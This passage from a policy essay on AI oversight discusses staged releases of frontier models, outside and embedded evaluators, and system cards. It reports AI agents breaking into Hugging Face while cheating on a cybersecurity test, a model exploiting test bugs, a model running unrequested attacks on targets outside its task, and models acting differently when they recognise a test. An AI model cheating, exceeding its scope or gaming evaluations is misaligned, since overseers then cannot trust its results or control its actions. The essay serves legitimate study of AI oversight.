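| English forensic code | The laboratory, with a summary for those who use the results | Before unsupervised casework | The laboratory or the regulator |
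| OMB memorandum | The agency, including an independent reviewer | Before relying on the system, by implication | The agency |
| US health software rule | Clinicians and other users, if they open the card | No requirement | No power to halt a hospital's use |
| Joint Commission guidance | The hospital, if it asks | No fixed time | The hospital |

None of these rules requires the people who sign off a system's outputs to have read its error rates. A court in England can also exclude forensic evidence, but by then the laboratory may have used up the sample.

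### Paperwork, delay and compliance

Critics say that such duties produce documents instead of safety. The EU's explanation for its delay gives them some support. According to the European Parliament and Council, technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, so the burden on companies was heavier than expected. A company that doesn't know which standard to follow may document everything, and a 200-page instruction manual doesn't help an officer who is looking at a face match.

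England has had a smaller version of this problem. The regulator had to tell practitioners that some extra declarations they were making had no basis in the code. In a memorandum on the new code, the Forensic Science Regulator (2025) estimates that the second version will save the police about £1 million a year at crime scenes, including at least £350,000 from no longer testing each batch of DNA swabs and similar supplies locally if they meet a recognised standard. This cut is sensible because a sterile swab should work the same way at every site. The same reasoning would not justify dropping local tests of a sepsis model or a DNA robot, whose performance can vary a great deal between sites.

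There is little evidence yet on compliance. The main EU duties haven't started, and published lists of federal AI uses show what agencies report, which may differ from what they do. The closest evidence is from the British face searches, where most forces could not show they had done the required audits, even though that duty was simple, cheap and easy to count. A vague duty, such as supporting AI literacy, will be harder to enforce because a force could claim to have met it by sending a single email.

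Much of the cost comes from proving compliance to outsiders. Showing existing results to staff costs comparatively little. If nobody had been allowed to sign a result until they had read the method's error rates, the Queensland laboratory would only have had to circulate results it already had and give its scientists an hour to read them.

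## Limited release and outside testing of frontier AI models

The EU and US rules mostly bind the company that sells a tool and the organisation that uses it. But hospitals and police forces increasingly buy tools that run on a general-purpose AI model from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The industry calls the most capable of these frontier models. For example, a start-up might sell software that drafts a hospital's discharge letters by sending each patient's notes to OpenAI's model. The start-up and the hospital can test the letters, but OpenAI decides who gets a new model first, which safeguards it has and who may examine it before release.

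### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued text one word at a time. OpenAI released only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full one, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, it watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers.

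Critics called OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 exaggerated or a publicity stunt, and in August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That doesn't show whether the delay was useful, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said beforehand how much misuse would stop the next release, and it couldn't take a version back once people had downloaded it.

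### Restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now run their frontier models on servers they control, so they can give different customers different versions and withdraw access later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting faults in software. The organisations were to use it to find and repair such faults before attackers had similar tools. The developer decides which defenders get this head start. A small hospital with old software may need the help as much as a bank does but is less likely to be chosen.

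OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June to what it called "trusted partners" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The first users needed White House approval, according to Mowshowitz in *GPT-5.6*. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. The second question matters to hospitals because a safeguard that blocks questions about poisons could also block those of a doctor treating an overdose.

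GPT-6 Astra had tighter restrictions. On 1 September OpenAI named it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the highest in its framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations and said paying ChatGPT users and other business customers would follow "over the coming days". According to Axios, OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

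Early access for selected customers over a few days can reveal crashes and obvious faults, but hardly any rare harms. The limit on functions probably protects the public more than the short period of early access did, provided that the refusals work.

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning that it sometimes did things its task did not allow. OpenAI held the model back because of this result, even though it had a launch date and a commercial reason to go ahead, whereas the Queensland laboratory launched its robot despite a bad result.

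It is unclear what result would have been good enough, or whether OpenAI had decided that before the tests. Delaying public release also doesn't limit a developer's own use of a model, so it would not have prevented an incident in July. OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

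### What outside testers received

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said its testers included the US and UK AI safety institutes and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. Testers of its o3 model received both early versions and the final candidates.

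METR could query the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) ran five tasks, without payment, to judge how much the model might speed up AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not check whether the model met Anthropic's own safety thresholds or assess its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

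A developer that can edit or approve a report can weaken it, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish an embarrassing report on Sol. METR detected cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the tests, more often than in any other public model it had evaluated. It was trying to estimate the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

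The tests also have too few difficult tasks. Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours on the same measure, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The result is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests or answers, were switched off for the tests. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

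Testing without the classifiers shows what could happen if they failed. Measuring the rate that ordinary customers would see requires a second test with everything switched on. The institute's findings came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after the first customers received Astra, so a hospital that chose an Astra-based tool in early September had to do so without them. It is unclear how long the institute had access to the model, or when OpenAI learned the results.

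### Why queries alone are too weak

Most of these testers could only send requests and study the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that this is not enough for a serious audit. A model can behave well on every request a tester thinks of and still fail on one that nobody tried. With access to the model's internals, a tester can calculate which changes to a request are most likely to produce a bad answer and use this to guide the search for failures. The tester can also retrain the model slightly to check for abilities that its normal training hides but does not remove.

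Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor could then check, for instance, whether a model scored well on a medical exam because the questions were in its training data. Corey Pickett's lawyers made a similar argument for reading TrueAllele's source code.

Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests AI models, is more concerned with when tests take place. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all internal use. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so passing more tests of the same kind would be weak evidence of safety.

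METR has tried assessing companies instead of individual releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it their most capable internal models and private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

Queries are still valuable. METR's cheating results and the British findings on Astra both came from watching what models did.

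Developers have good reasons to limit deeper access. Anyone who copies a model's internal numbers can run it without safeguards, and a competitor could profit from its training methods. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, software that lets auditors run analyses without downloading the model, and legal agreements. METR restricts its systems to approved devices and lets researchers read only the transcripts they are permitted to see (METR, 2026). Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR reports in its *Updates* that it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk is smaller if evaluators work on the developer's premises and the model stays there.

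### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. But Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. They were right, because Accenture could lose more by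 offending Anthropic than it would gain from a critical report. METR is in a stronger position because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

METR's team began work inside Anthropic in October. OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the arrangements are public in some detail:

| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Control over publication |
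|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and about the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | From October 2026 | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff with selected models, training records and approved employees | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
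| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal tests | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that are only in internal use |

The terms of METR's access at Anthropic come from *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

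At OpenAI, METR will also study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

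OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot limits what outside assessors can see and publish. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo, another assessor, can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can say publicly what OpenAI refused them, and Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both protections are useful, but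 the second depends on the committee acting on the findings.

Outside researchers need enough time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

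An earlier project at Anthropic suggests what outside reviewers can learn from deeper access. METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could hardly have reached this view from a public summary, and a developer that judges whether its own models have crossed a threshold needs this kind of disagreement.

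Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but removing the evidence leaves the public trusting METR instead of Anthropic. NIST's team refused to inspect DNA laboratories' data privately because of the same problem. For frontier models, private inspection is probably still worthwhile, since the alternative for now is the developer's word alone.

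Neither company's new embedded programme appears to have published a report by the start of December, when Transluce's six weeks were about to begin.

### Protection for uninvited testers

Embedded evaluators and institutes test AI models at the developer's invitation. Many other people, including academics, journalists and doctors, also find faults in these models, but developers' terms of service often forbid the requests that such tests require. A doctor who checks whether a hospital's chatbot would recommend a fatal dose could have their account suspended.

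*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Developers worry that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher, so the proposal would let independent bodies such as universities vouch for testers beforehand, and would protect only those who follow rules on disclosure and privacy.

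Progress since then has been limited. In October 2024 the US government declined to exempt this kind of research from a copyright law against bypassing technical protections, partly because it thought account bans and terms of service were the main obstacles to the research. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a standard form for reporting faults and a way to send each report to every developer the fault might affect. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has made both promises in full.

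A safe harbour for outsiders would not cover employees who talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would make it harder for embedded evaluators to learn about problems.

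### What a buyer learns from a system card

Developers release most frontier models with a system card, a report on the tests they ran before release. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, includes training, the decision to release, scores on standard tests and the risk that the model could help with weapons. Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's cards leave out much of what Anthropic's contain. METR staff have contributed to STREAM, a standard for what developers should report about their tests, but in 2025 the standard focused on chemical and biological weapons (METR, 2025).

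For a hospital, a card is a form of developmental validation that can give useful warnings. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card that the model had sometimes fabricated research results, so a hospital using it for discharge letters should check them for invented facts. But the hospital can't tell from the card what share of its letters would contain invented facts, because that also depends on the start-up's instructions to the model, the records it sends and how carefully doctors read the drafts.

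The hospital therefore has to test the finished product on a large enough sample of its own patients' records. Suppose one letter in 200 contains a dangerous made-up detail, such as a drug the patient never took. At 100 letters a day, the hospital would send out a dangerous one every two days on average, unless a doctor caught it. A trial of 50 letters would have a 78 per cent chance of missing the problem, compared with about 5 per cent for a trial of 600. Someone also has to compare the letters with the full records, because a well-written letter can omit an allergy without looking incomplete.

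Police forces have the same work to do with their own material, and they also need to test for refusals. A detective might want help understanding a malicious program on a suspect's laptop, and a model that refuses advanced cyber requests may refuse hers as it would an attacker's. The developer's restricted version might provide that help, but only if the developer approves the force as a user.

Buyers should ask which version of the model their tool uses and insist on notice before it changes. They can then rerun their stored test records on the new version, as screening programmes can with old mammograms. A model may also become unavailable. Buntz reports that the public had no access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a US government export-control directive. A hospital that depends on one model for its discharge letters needs a second model it has already tested, or enough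 staff who can still write the letters themselves.
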